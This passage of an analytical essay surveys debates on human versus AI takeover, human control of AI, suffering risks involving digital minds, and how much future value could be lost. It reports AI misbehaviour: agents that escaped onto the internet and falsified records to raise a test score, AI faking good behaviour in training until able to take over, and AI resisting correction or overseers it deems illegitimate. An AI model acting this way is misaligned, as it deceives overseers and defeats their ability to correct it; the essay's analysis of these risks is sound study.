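Once a society recognises a moral mistake, it still has to change what it does. If Americans decided that eating meat was a moral catastrophe, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs, and farmers would have to plant different crops. Such changes might take decades in a society that was deeply in debt, had a constitution that was almost impossible to amend, or had an economy that depended on the labour of digital minds.

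The record of reform is also less reassuring for farm animals and digital minds, because the victims of slavery and segregation could protest, organise and fight. Farm animals cannot do these things. Digital minds might be able to speak, but the companies that made them could train them to say that they were content. Openness is therefore a weaker safeguard for beings that cannot object to their treatment.

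Williams thinks that faster moral progress would justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, possibly including some loss of privacy so that researchers could learn more about society. He concedes that such measures might turn out to be wrong. He does not discuss the risk that data collected to uncover hidden injustices would also help a future dictator find dissidents.

### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

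In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a dictator with obedient AI would be worse than a takeover by misaligned AI. If the dictator would instead be much better, human control would be worth defending even when the wrong people have it.

Davidson first compares AI systems with a randomly chosen person, and he expects the AI systems to live up to human moral standards better. He reasons that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish and cruel, and that ordinary life still sometimes does. AI developers, however, can monitor a system throughout its training and reward it for being honest, kind and open-minded.

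But the people or AI systems that take over the world would not be randomly chosen. Davidson points out that we know far less about the values of future AI systems than about those of people, most of whom care about things like love, games and friendship. This greater uncertainty can reverse the comparison, so that AI systems are better than people on average but worse among those who seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moral quality follows a bell curve. People have an average score of 50 and a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 10, while AI systems have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. If only those who score below 30 would seize power, the people who did so would average about 26 and the AI systems about 14.

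Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on what they would do with it than on whether they respect the law and other people's rights. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good goals, and he expects people would recognise those goals.

He is more worried about what staging a coup would reveal about a human's character. People who want to rule the world are unusually likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, motives that developers have no reason to train into an AI system. Human rulers might also make disastrous mistakes when dealing with threats or dangerous technologies, unless they took good advice from AI.

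Some of Davidson's own points favour human rulers. Many tyrants treat people badly to stay in power, so one whose power was secure might become kinder. He also admits that future AI systems may be less kind than those of early 2025. More of their training will consist of tasks such as programming, which computers can score automatically, and this may reward a drive to finish work quickly more than decency. A system shaped mainly by such training might use much of the future for something people would consider worthless.

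The LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* contains stronger objections. One is that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good values, because a sufficiently capable AI system would behave well whatever its goals. Doing so would earn it rewards until it was strong enough to take over. Other participants noted that systems trained by trial and error often learn goals their designers did not intend. If those goals are alien to us, many of them would lead to human extinction.

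Human rulers usually want other people to exist, even if only to live in fear of them. As long as people survive, they or their descendants may one day reform the regime, which extinction would make impossible. One participant added that most dictators care mainly about what happens near them, so people in distant galaxies might live well. Another replied that many people have strong and ugly views about how everyone else should live, and that a ruler determined to survive as long as possible would not leave distant resources to others.

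A tyrant with advanced AI might not need people. Past conquerors spared many of their subjects because they depended on them for labour, armies and company, but machines might provide all three. One participant argued that an unconstrained Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity and replaced the dead with beings he preferred.

The hope of later reform is a good reason to prefer a fragile dictatorship to extinction, but a weak reason to prefer a permanent one. As a regime becomes more secure, reform becomes less likely, until it depends almost entirely on the ruler having a change of heart. Shared human values then matter more, because a dictator who remembers affection and grief might have some reason to change. How reassuring this is depends on how unusual the people who seize power are.

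The difficulty of alignment probably matters more than either side's view of human nature. If alignment is easy, an AI system that escaped human control might still have learned decent values. If it is hard, the system could have almost any goals, and we could infer little about them from Davidson's evidence, which comes from the friendly chatbots of early 2025. One participant in the discussion noted that the difficulty affects both how likely an AI takeover is and how bad it would be.

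We can conclude that a human takeover is worth preventing without settling this comparison. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that stopping one would often lead to no takeover at all. The commenter also thought a coup attempt would make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI with enormous power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. Suppose a world without a takeover is worth 100, a human dictatorship 10 and an AI takeover 0. If stopping the dictator led to no takeover 70% of the time and to an AI takeover 30% of the time, the expected value would be 70, seven times that of letting the dictator win.

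The comparison matters more for deciding how valuable alignment research is. If developers succeed at alignment, someone will control very powerful AI, and the result depends on who that is. Participants in the LessWrong discussion doubted that even US government control would reliably turn out well. One pointed out that alignment research makes the most difference in close cases, so the relevant comparison is between worlds where alignment barely succeeds and worlds where it barely fails. AI systems that are barely misaligned may still have kept some human values.

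### Human control as an aim

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. The second is that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents. The third is that independent experts should check how well developers manage the risks. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham added that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future.

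The AI company Anthropic states a different aim in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to train its Claude models. The document counts a global takeover by people who use AI to seize power illegitimately, explicitly including Anthropic and its employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, left human misuse out of his 2021 argument. The document asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, stresses that this applies even if the request comes from Anthropic.

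The table shows which of Ord's dystopias each aim would rule out if everyone achieved it.

| Aim | A world nobody wants | A world enforced by a few | A world most people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans always control AI | No, because people can trap one another | No, because the rulers are human | No |
| Elected governments shape AI | No, because rival governments can trap one another | Yes, for as long as the elections stay free | No, because voters choose it |
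| AI refuses to help people seize power illegitimately | No, because nobody has to seize power | Only partly, because a ruler may come to power legally | No |

Burnham was responding to a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Human control is a sensible answer to that danger, but it is much less useful against a dictator, because "AI does what we want" also describes a dictatorship if "we" means the dictator and his allies. Burnham's remark about elected governments rules out that reading, but it is not one of the four principles, and an elected government can still cancel the next election.

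Two of Burnham's principles could help more than his headline aim. Independent inspectors might discover a secret loyalty if someone asks them to look for one, and openness about new capabilities would make it harder for a small group to keep the strongest models to itself. The fourth principle could have the opposite effect. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said developers should consider how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". That would keep the models from terrorists, but it is also the kind of exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, and a government may not remain a good actor.

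Anthropic's aim addresses enforced dystopia because an AI system that refuses illegal orders could replace the protection that human soldiers used to provide. This protection works only for systems trained to refuse, and a ruler could use another company's models or force Anthropic to retrain its own. *Claude's new constitution* also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so the company could train a specialised model differently. The legal publication Lawfare criticises the name "constitution" because a real constitution limits the ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's document does not bind the company in that way.

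Another of the document's priorities is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. Claude can respect this and still refuse to take part in a coup, as long as it does not resist when its legitimate overseers correct or retrain it. If the overseers themselves are plotting the coup, Claude would have to judge whether their authority is still legitimate, perhaps from false information they had given it. A system that concluded too readily that its overseers had lost their legitimacy could itself threaten human control.

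The two aims also differ in how long they are meant to apply. Anthropic asks Claude to respect human oversight "during the current phase of development", while Burnham said that humans must keep control "always". Taken literally, this would stop later generations from knowingly sharing power with AI systems, even if those systems turned out to be wiser than people and to matter morally. Burnham was probably thinking of the next few years, but an international agreement that wrote "always" into law and used machines to enforce it would itself be a small lock-in.

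Neither aim would prevent a terrible future that most people want, since no one in it is seizing power and the governments may well be elected. To guard against that, people would need a way to undo what they now think is right. Williams suggests that legislatures write laws that expire unless the people who have lived under them choose to renew them. Under a similar rule for AI, any instruction to defend a principle permanently would lapse after, say, twenty years, and a new generation would have to decide whether it still agreed.

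## Vast suffering without an AI takeover

A free and peaceful society could still make trillions of farm animals or digital minds miserable, and keep renewing the laws that allow it. Researchers call the danger of suffering on this scale a suffering risk, or s-risk. Having laws expire every twenty years protects the people who vote on renewing them, but does little for farm animals or digital minds because they can't vote.

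### How much suffering is vast?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Significant here means relative to the expected future suffering that we could influence. Max Daniel's *S-risks* (2017) instead requires that the suffering be severe and vastly exceed all suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Daniel compares the severity to that of factory farming, where a hen in a battery cage may have a life so bad that it would have been better if it had never begun.

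These definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose all the suffering on Earth so far equals 1 unit. If we expect a million units in the future, an event that adds 100 more is an s-risk under Daniel's definition, but it raises the expected total by only 0.01%, so it may not be significant under the 2016 definition. If we expect almost no future suffering, an event that adds half a unit is significant under the 2016 definition but too small under Daniel's.

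Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) gives a third definition. According to Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, Baumann adds up all the suffering a future might contain and says there is an s-risk if the total could be astronomical and larger than ever before. Rozas objects to using the total. One difficulty is that a total can rise just because there are more lives. If the population grew a thousandfold while each life became ten times less painful, total suffering would be a hundred times what it is now, although everyone would be better off. Daniel's definition avoids this problem because ordinary aches and disappointments are not severe.

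All of these definitions count suffering without subtracting happiness. If they did subtract it, enough happiness on other planets could offset a planet full of torture.

### Overlap with existential catastrophe

Because happiness does not cancel suffering in these definitions, an s-risk can come true in a future that is very good on balance. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by about 100 trillion to one, but there would be ten billion happy beings for each of them. Althaus and Gloor call this an s-risk but not an existential risk. If one unhappy life cancels one happy life, the event destroys a ten-billionth of the future's value. The event would destroy more than half of that value only if each unhappy life outweighed more than five billion happy ones.

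Daniel introduces s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, with outcomes even worse than extinction, but he allows for exceptions, such as a universe in which a quarter is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness. Suppose everyone had expected a wholly happy universe, worth 100. If suffering and happiness count equally, the mixed universe is worth 75 − 25 = 50. The loss is 50%, exactly the lower of the two thresholds that Greaves considers reasonable. If suffering counts double, the mixed universe is worth 25 and the loss is 75%. If it counts triple, the mixed universe is worth nothing, and at any higher weight painless extinction would have been better.

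So two people could agree on every fact about this universe and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. Duration also matters, because Greaves requires an existential catastrophe to be permanent, so even enormous suffering would not count if later ages went on as normal.

### Digital minds without protection

Preventing an AI takeover would not remove the danger of vast suffering. A misaligned AI that took over might create minds that suffer, for instance as workers, but an aligned AI might also create them if its owners wanted it to. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that solving alignment is probably neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. It might not be necessary because a misaligned AI could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing.

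Some s-risks are by-products of large projects. Daniel illustrates how this might happen with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician, Matt, has to persuade Greta, a digital copy of a person, to run her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. To fit six months into five seconds, the computer would have to run her mind about three million times faster than a brain. Matt makes Greta suffer because it is the quickest way to deliver his product, not because he hates her.

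One suffering digital copy of Greta is not an s-risk, but a company that can run one copy can run millions. Rozas notes that creating artificial sentient beings in large numbers, for example to experiment on them, could be very cheap and profitable. A drug company might test a treatment on a million simulated patients before trying it on people. Patients simulated in enough detail to predict pain accurately might also feel pain.

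People might not notice AI suffering. Daniel worries that the first sentient AI systems could be "voiceless", or unable to communicate in written language. A system that controls a warehouse or designs computer chips doesn't need to chat, so if it suffered, its users would see only that the work was getting done.

### Animals beyond Earth

Space settlers might take animals with them, as livestock or to populate forests and oceans on other planets. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) expects space colonisation to increase total suffering. Althaus and Gloor do not think good values and better technology will be enough to prevent this. Technology has improved many human lives, but its effect on animals has been negative because it made factory farming possible.

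Wild animals can suffer even though no one farms them. Most fish and insects produce far more young than can survive, and the surplus starve, freeze or get eaten within days. If people established ecosystems on a thousand barren planets, probably with good intentions, they would repeat this on each one. DiGiovanni classes suffering that arises without anyone's intervention separately as natural s-risks, but here people would have chosen to start the process.

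Livestock seem less likely than wild animals to be a source of vast suffering in space. An animal eats several times more food energy than its meat provides, which is a serious waste on a spaceship or in a sealed colony, and settlers could probably grow meat from cells. They may have more reason to spread wild ecosystems, which many people value for their own sake. But planets offer only a thin layer of habitable surface, while computers could use the energy of a whole star. Digital minds that can suffer, if they are possible, could therefore come to far outnumber animals.

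### Cruel and fanatical rulers

DiGiovanni uses the term "agential" for s-risks in which powerful beings cause harm on purpose. A sadistic human ruler enjoys the suffering of others, while a fanatical one may take no pleasure in it but believes that heretics or traitors deserve it, or that a sacred goal justifies any amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor also mention human-controlled futures in which dangerous ideologies win.

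As Davidson argued, people who seize power are unusually likely to be callous or vengeful, and digital minds would remove the limits on what they could do. Every victim of a tyrant has so far eventually died, but a ruler with Matt's technology could copy a dissident, run the copies at high speed and never let them die. Many people have believed in a hell where sinners suffer forever and considered it just, and a fanatical state that could build such a hell might see doing so as its duty.

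Fanaticism may be more dangerous than sadism under a permanent regime. A sadist's successor might not share his tastes, but thousands of officials can sincerely adopt a doctrine, and a regime could train its AI systems to apply it. Deliberate cruelty would probably be rarer than neglect, but it could produce far more suffering per computer because the ruler would choose the worst experiences to inflict.

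### Threats between rival powers

Althaus and Gloor point out that if only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other can extort concessions by threatening to cause terrible suffering.

Suppose state B wants a group of asteroids worth 10 to it. It tells state A that unless A gives them up, it will create a billion suffering minds, which would cost B 1. B gains nothing from the suffering itself. If A yields with probability p, B's average gain is

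10 × p − 1 × (1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is above about 9%. If B thinks A will yield half the time, the threat looks well worth making, and half of such threats will fail. B then has to carry out the threat or lose its credibility. It may not even have a choice if, to make the threat convincing, it had already ordered its AI systems to act automatically.

A's best defence might be a reputation for never giving in, since a state that believed this would have no reason to make the threat. But leaders misjudge one another, and a single mistake could lead to the threat being carried out. Both sides could also agree in advance that their AI negotiators will threaten something less horrible. If the talks then failed, the loss would be smaller, and neither side would have given up any bargaining power. Each side would have to trust that the other's AI systems really had those instructions.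 Researchers use the term "safe Pareto improvements" for arrangements that leave each side at least as well off, however the bargaining goes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists plans for further work on them in 2027.

### What experts expect of digital minds

Most of these routes matter far more if digital minds are possible and numerous. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about this in February and March of that year. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who reported no specific expertise. Half of them took more than an hour, and many explained their answers in writing.

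The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience. It counted only those that can benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a human can.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% likely |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% likely |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% likely |
| By 2040? | 40% likely |
| By 2050? | 50% likely |
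| By 2100? | 65% likely |
| How long after the first until their combined welfare capacity equals that of a billion humans? | 5 years |
| That of a trillion humans? | 10 years |
| How good will their welfare be overall after ten years, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive)? | 5 |

For the last three questions, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

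The main reason for expecting such fast growth is that software is easy to copy. Some estimates put the human brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a digital mind needs about that much, a trillion of them need 10²⁷. In written answers, some respondents reasoned that this much effective computing power might already exist when the first digital mind appears. Others expected shortages of energy, money or demand. A few thought growth would take hundreds or thousands of years, which raised the mean answer for a trillion digital minds to nearly 500 years, excluding those who answered "never".

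Among those who answered the question about digital minds' welfare, 20% expected it to be negative overall. They feared that training might be painful, that the work would be dull and that users would treat digital minds as tools. Optimists argued that developers could design them to enjoy their tasks, and that happy digital workers might be more productive and easier to sell.

People who agree to spend an hour on a survey about digital minds probably take the subject more seriously than most, which may have raised the estimates. For 2040, the seven professional forecasters gave a median of only 15%, against about 50% for the researchers on digital minds, but seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion. A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and others is evidence against such a bias. Its 582 AI researchers gave a median of 70% for AI with subjective experience by 2100, slightly higher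 than the 65% in the digital minds survey. However, nobody in either group has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so their agreement may only show that they have read the same arguments.

The survey also provides little information about the amount of suffering. Welfare capacity measures how much could go well or badly rather than how much actually does. An overall score of 5 is compatible with a tenth of all digital minds living in misery, and Caviola and Saad warn that a positive total could include catastrophes. The welfare question covered only the first ten years and did not ask participants to assume that humans would still be in charge.

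### When does total welfare turn negative?

Suppose there are H = 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of +1, and N = 1 trillion digital minds. A share s of the digital minds suffer, with a welfare of −b each, and the others have a welfare of +g each. Total welfare is then

H + N × [(1 − s) × g − s × b].

It turns negative when s is greater than

(H + N × g) ÷ [N × (g + b)].

The answer varies enormously with g and b.

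| Welfare of the other digital minds (g) | Intensity of suffering (b) | Share that must suffer before the total turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as happy as humans | 1 | 50.5% |
| 1, as happy as humans | 10 | 9.2% |
| 0, neither good nor bad | 1 | 1% |
| 0, neither good nor bad | 10 | 0.1% |

How much suffering can be offset depends heavily on the welfare of the digital minds that do not suffer. If they enjoy life as much as people do, they can offset a great deal of misery. If they feel nothing good or bad, only humans can offset it, and ten billion happy humans can offset at most ten billion equally unhappy digital minds, or 1% of the total. A company that ignored welfare might easily produce such neutral workers.

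Moral weight matters just as much. If a digital mind counted for a hundredth of a human, a trillion of them would count as much as the ten billion humans. With b = 1, total welfare would then reach zero only if every digital mind suffered. Anyone certain that computers cannot feel would set the weight at zero, and total welfare would depend only on the humans.

A future can become an existential catastrophe well before its total welfare is negative. If everyone had expected all the digital minds in the first row to be happy, the expected value would have been 1.01 trillion. Each digital mind that suffers instead lowers the total by 2, so the loss passes 50% of the expected value when about a quarter of them suffer, and 90% when about 45% do. If the suffering were permanent, the first loss would count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's lower threshold, and the second under the higher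 one.

All these figures assume that one being's happiness can make up for another's misery, which many philosophers deny.

### How much priority should suffering have?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that place more weight on preventing suffering than on creating happiness. In a moderate version, it might take ten units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. In the strictest versions, no number of happy lives can make up for one life of torture, and the critical share in the table falls to zero.

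Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for all possible futures, including terrible ones. In their view, this is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio a person requires for happiness to outweigh suffering. If the expected ratio is 100 to 1, someone who requires ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering should welcome humanity's survival, but someone who requires a thousand should not. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists estimated the ratio at a million to one. They consider this far too high, given how little anyone knows about the far future. They expect more happiness than suffering, but they think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely, wonderful futures, so the typical future may be worse than the average suggests.

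People who weigh happiness and suffering equally can reply that if humanity's descendants care about both, they will probably create much more happiness than the amount of suffering anyone could prevent, so ensuring that they exist would be more important. Althaus and Gloor accept this concern as valid but argue that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than achieving the best ones, which requires getting almost everything right. They also note that hardly anyone works on avoiding the worst futures. How well this answers the objection depends on what people can do to prevent such futures, and Daniel admitted in 2017 that researchers had probably not yet found the most effective measures.

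The two priorities often call for different work. A shelter that helps people survive a pandemic makes extinction less likely but does nothing to improve the future that follows. Daniel gives the opposite example of an AI system that is certain to shut down after a thousand years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, but it would stop the system from causing suffering for longer than that. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) considers suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together, partly because measures against one may make another more likely.

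The strictest suffering-focused views hold that no happiness can make up for extreme suffering. This implies that a painless end to all life would be better than any future people are likely to get, which most people find unacceptable. Advocates of reducing s-risks generally don't try to act on this implication. Tomasik wants to make an intergalactic future better without opposing other people's dreams of space travel, and Althaus and Gloor recommend compromise with those who want humanity to spread. They add that someone unsure which moral view is right could imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its plausibility. Suffering-focused views could then secure some of the budget without a majority.

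### Would anyone let it happen?

Daniel thinks a universe full of suffering is probable enough to worry about, even though hardly anyone wants one. He considers it very unlikely that people would create large numbers of suffering AI systems on purpose, but argues that most of the danger comes from accidents, indifference and conflict. Factory farming exists because people want cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer, and most wars aren't started out of a desire to cause suffering either.

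There are also many routes to vast suffering, and Althaus and Gloor warn that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a nearly 10% chance of at least one, by the same arithmetic as Williams's. The routes described here are not independent, though, because most of them require digital minds that can suffer. If such minds are impossible, most of the routes are impossible too.

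Althaus and Gloor acknowledge in a footnote that a process that doesn't account for welfare might accidentally create happy minds as well as unhappy ones. They still expect the harm to outweigh the benefit if one gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness.

Unlike a blind process, people in power can also correct a by-product they dislike. How often they would do so probably depends on what it costs. If a small change in training could make digital workers content, mild concern among voters or customers might be enough to bring it about. If the change made their labour 20% more expensive, companies that adopted it would lose business to those that did not. Similarly, many shoppers who dislike battery cages still buy the cheaper eggs.

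Researchers who take s-risks seriously disagree about how likely they are. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. Both could be right if moderate s-risks are fairly likely and the worst ones are unlikely. In that case, the argument for working on the worst ones depends more on how bad they would be.

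### AI welfare and human control

One way to reduce the danger would be to protect AI systems before anyone knows whether they can suffer. Anthropic took a small step in this direction on 8 October 2026 with its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which added rules on abusive behaviour towards its models that took effect on 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or the testing of models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that Claude enforces the ban mainly by ending the conversation.

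Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, attacked the thinking behind such measures in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), three weeks before the ban. He states that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He gives evidence that consciousness may depend on being alive, because it probably evolved to help organisms survive. He also objects to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which tells the model that its moral status is deeply uncertain. He mainly fears that a system that believes it may be conscious and have rights could be impossible to control.

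Suleyman illustrates the danger with about 1,200 AI agents whose only task was to get a high score on a test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and falsified records to hide what they had done. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had imprisoned them unfairly. The incident supports his view that AI systems are already hard to control, but it is weaker evidence against welfare training, because the agents were only trying to raise their score. A better test would be to train one of two otherwise identical models to hold these ideas about its welfare, then compare how readily each accepts correction or shutdown.

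His argument about control does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. A system that wrongly believed it was a prisoner might resist just as hard as a real prisoner, so people who are confident that AI cannot suffer still have a reason to care about what developers teach it.

Suleyman also rightly points out that if Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about its moral status, those expressions are not evidence of whether it is conscious. But the same is true of denials from a model trained to deny having feelings. *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Suleyman would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. Under either company's approach, that evidence would have to come from something other than the models' statements, such as their internal workings.

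The October ban barely limits human control. Claude can leave a conversation with an abusive user, but Anthropic can still study, retrain or switch off the model. Other protections would conflict with human control much more directly. Caviola and Saad point out that many safety measures involve constant monitoring, shutdown, or changes to a system's memory and preferences. People would consider all of these serious wrongs if done to a human. If digital minds had a right to refuse them, developers would lose some of their main tools for correcting a misaligned system.

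The survey participants were divided on whether the two aims would mostly conflict. Their median answer was 4 on a scale from 1 (conflict) to 7 (mutual support). Some expected the aims to support each other, because a system that shares its developers' goals needs less coercion, and tools that reveal its internal states could help detect both deception and distress. Others feared that early safety rules could become permanent and leave digital minds without protection long after the emergency had passed.

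Companies could avoid much of the conflict by not creating digital minds until they understood them better. The participants leaned slightly towards thinking a moratorium until 2040 would be good, and Suleyman also wants to keep AI from becoming conscious. But when Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital minds people would create intentionally, the median answer was only 37%. If the rest arise as a side effect of making AI more capable, a company could break a moratorium without knowing it.

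## Losing most of the achievable value while humanity thrives

A society could treat every digital mind well, or never create any, and still end up with a small fraction of the value it could have had. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that this could happen even in a free, rich and peaceful world.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time. People can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they bargain instead of going to war. Nature has recovered, and hardly any animals or digital minds suffer. Most people would be delighted to leave this world to their descendants, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it may be worth far less than half of what humanity could achieve.

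On their scale, extinction without a worthwhile successor is 0 and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. Comparisons with gambles set the values in between. For example, a guaranteed future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great" and one worth more than 0.9 a "eutopia".

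If the common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than having the utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems wrong at first, and add that tossing the coin might still be wrong because it would risk everyone's lives.

### How a good world could fall short

The common-sense utopia may be too small. If every extra happy life makes the world better, a galaxy full of happy lives could be worth billions of times more than one solar system of them. The people in the solar system would not notice the loss, because a larger civilisation would not make their own lives better.

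Philosophers disagree about whether extra lives add value. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the best use of limited resources might be an enormous population with modestly good lives. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds a certain level, so the same population might add no value. A civilisation that followed one of these views could lose nearly all achievable value according to the other.

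Technology may also force a choice between theories of wellbeing that have similar practical implications today. Curing an illness usually makes a person happier, satisfies their wishes and lets them do more with their life. But engineers who could design minds might build "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss and have no friends, knowledge or goals. If only happiness matters, a civilisation of artists and explorers wastes resources that could have run more of these machines, whereas building the machines would be wasteful if friendship and achievement matter too.

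Society could give digital minds too few rights or too many. Digital minds that people own like software might have much worse lives than they could have had, even if they never suffer. If digital minds had full voting rights, they might soon outnumber human voters and run society, which would be a great loss if human values have special importance. Future leaders might also care less about later generations. If they discount the future by 2% a year, happiness a thousand years away counts for a few billionths as much as the same happiness today.

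### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity:

V = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N,

where each factor is between 0 and 1. If ten factors are at 90% each, V is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they are at 70% each, V is about 3%. One bad factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent world. Factors of 94%, 98%, 3%, 89%, 99% and 87% have an average of 78%, but their product is only 2%.

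Nobody knows how high the factors will be, so *No Easy Eutopia* also treats them as random. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value of V is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures reach half of that.

The model's result depends on how finely we divide the factors. Someone who counts freedom of speech, movement and religion separately will get a lower value for the same world than someone who counts freedom once. With twenty factors at 90% each, only 12% of the value remains. More importantly, the model is persuasive to the extent that moral mistakes spoil the value of whatever else goes well. Severe chronic pain can do this to a person's life, but a dull job usually doesn't.

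The factors may also rise and fall together. A society that thinks carefully about animals will probably think carefully about digital minds. If the five random factors always had the same value, the average of V would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Correlation therefore makes the problem much smaller, but most futures would still fall short.

In the online discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, his announcement of the series, MacAskill noted that correlation between factors is an argument for a single decision-maker. Suppose five independent groups each settle one factor, and each has a 20% chance of getting it right. All five would succeed only 0.03% of the time. One ruler who gets either everything right or everything wrong might succeed 20% of the time. MacAskill said he was torn about this, because he has a strong presumption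 in favour of liberal, decentralised societies. The argument assumes that the outcome would not have negative value if the ruler failed.

A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors doesn't fix this, because two negatives multiply to a positive, and a future with both cruelty and oppression could count as good. It would be better to let only the quality of lives be negative and multiply it by the number of lives. But then settling more planets would make a miserable civilisation worse, so we could no longer assume that raising a factor always helps.

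In April 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited EA Forum readers to put questions to Moorhouse, who said in his answers that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and did not consider them very unlikely. Including them could change the conclusion a great deal. If 90% of the futures in which humanity survives are worth 0.15 on average and the other 10% are worth −0.5, the average across all of them is 0.085. Replacing the negative futures with ones worth 0 would raise it to 0.135.

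### Easygoing and fussy views

A moral view is easygoing if many different futures are nearly as good as the best one by its standards, and fussy if only a few are. Moorhouse and MacAskill count a view as fussy if it implies that a mostly great future is very unlikely (a chance of less than 1%, say), assuming that humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it is.

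On one group of views, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. If q is the share of reachable resources that a civilisation uses, and e is how efficiently it turns them into value compared with the best possible use, then

V = q × e.

There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. A civilisation that used 80% of all resources with 60% efficiency would achieve 48% of the possible value, which is slightly too little to count as mostly great.

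High efficiency may be very hard to achieve, because the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what future minds could feel, but the range of possible experiences is probably much wider than the human range.

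These views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system. Many people see this as a reason to think that value has an upper limit.

If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it makes little practical difference. Let U be the value that exists elsewhere, r the value that humanity adds, and k a constant that controls how quickly value levels off. A simple function is

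V = 1 − e^(−(U + r) ÷ k),

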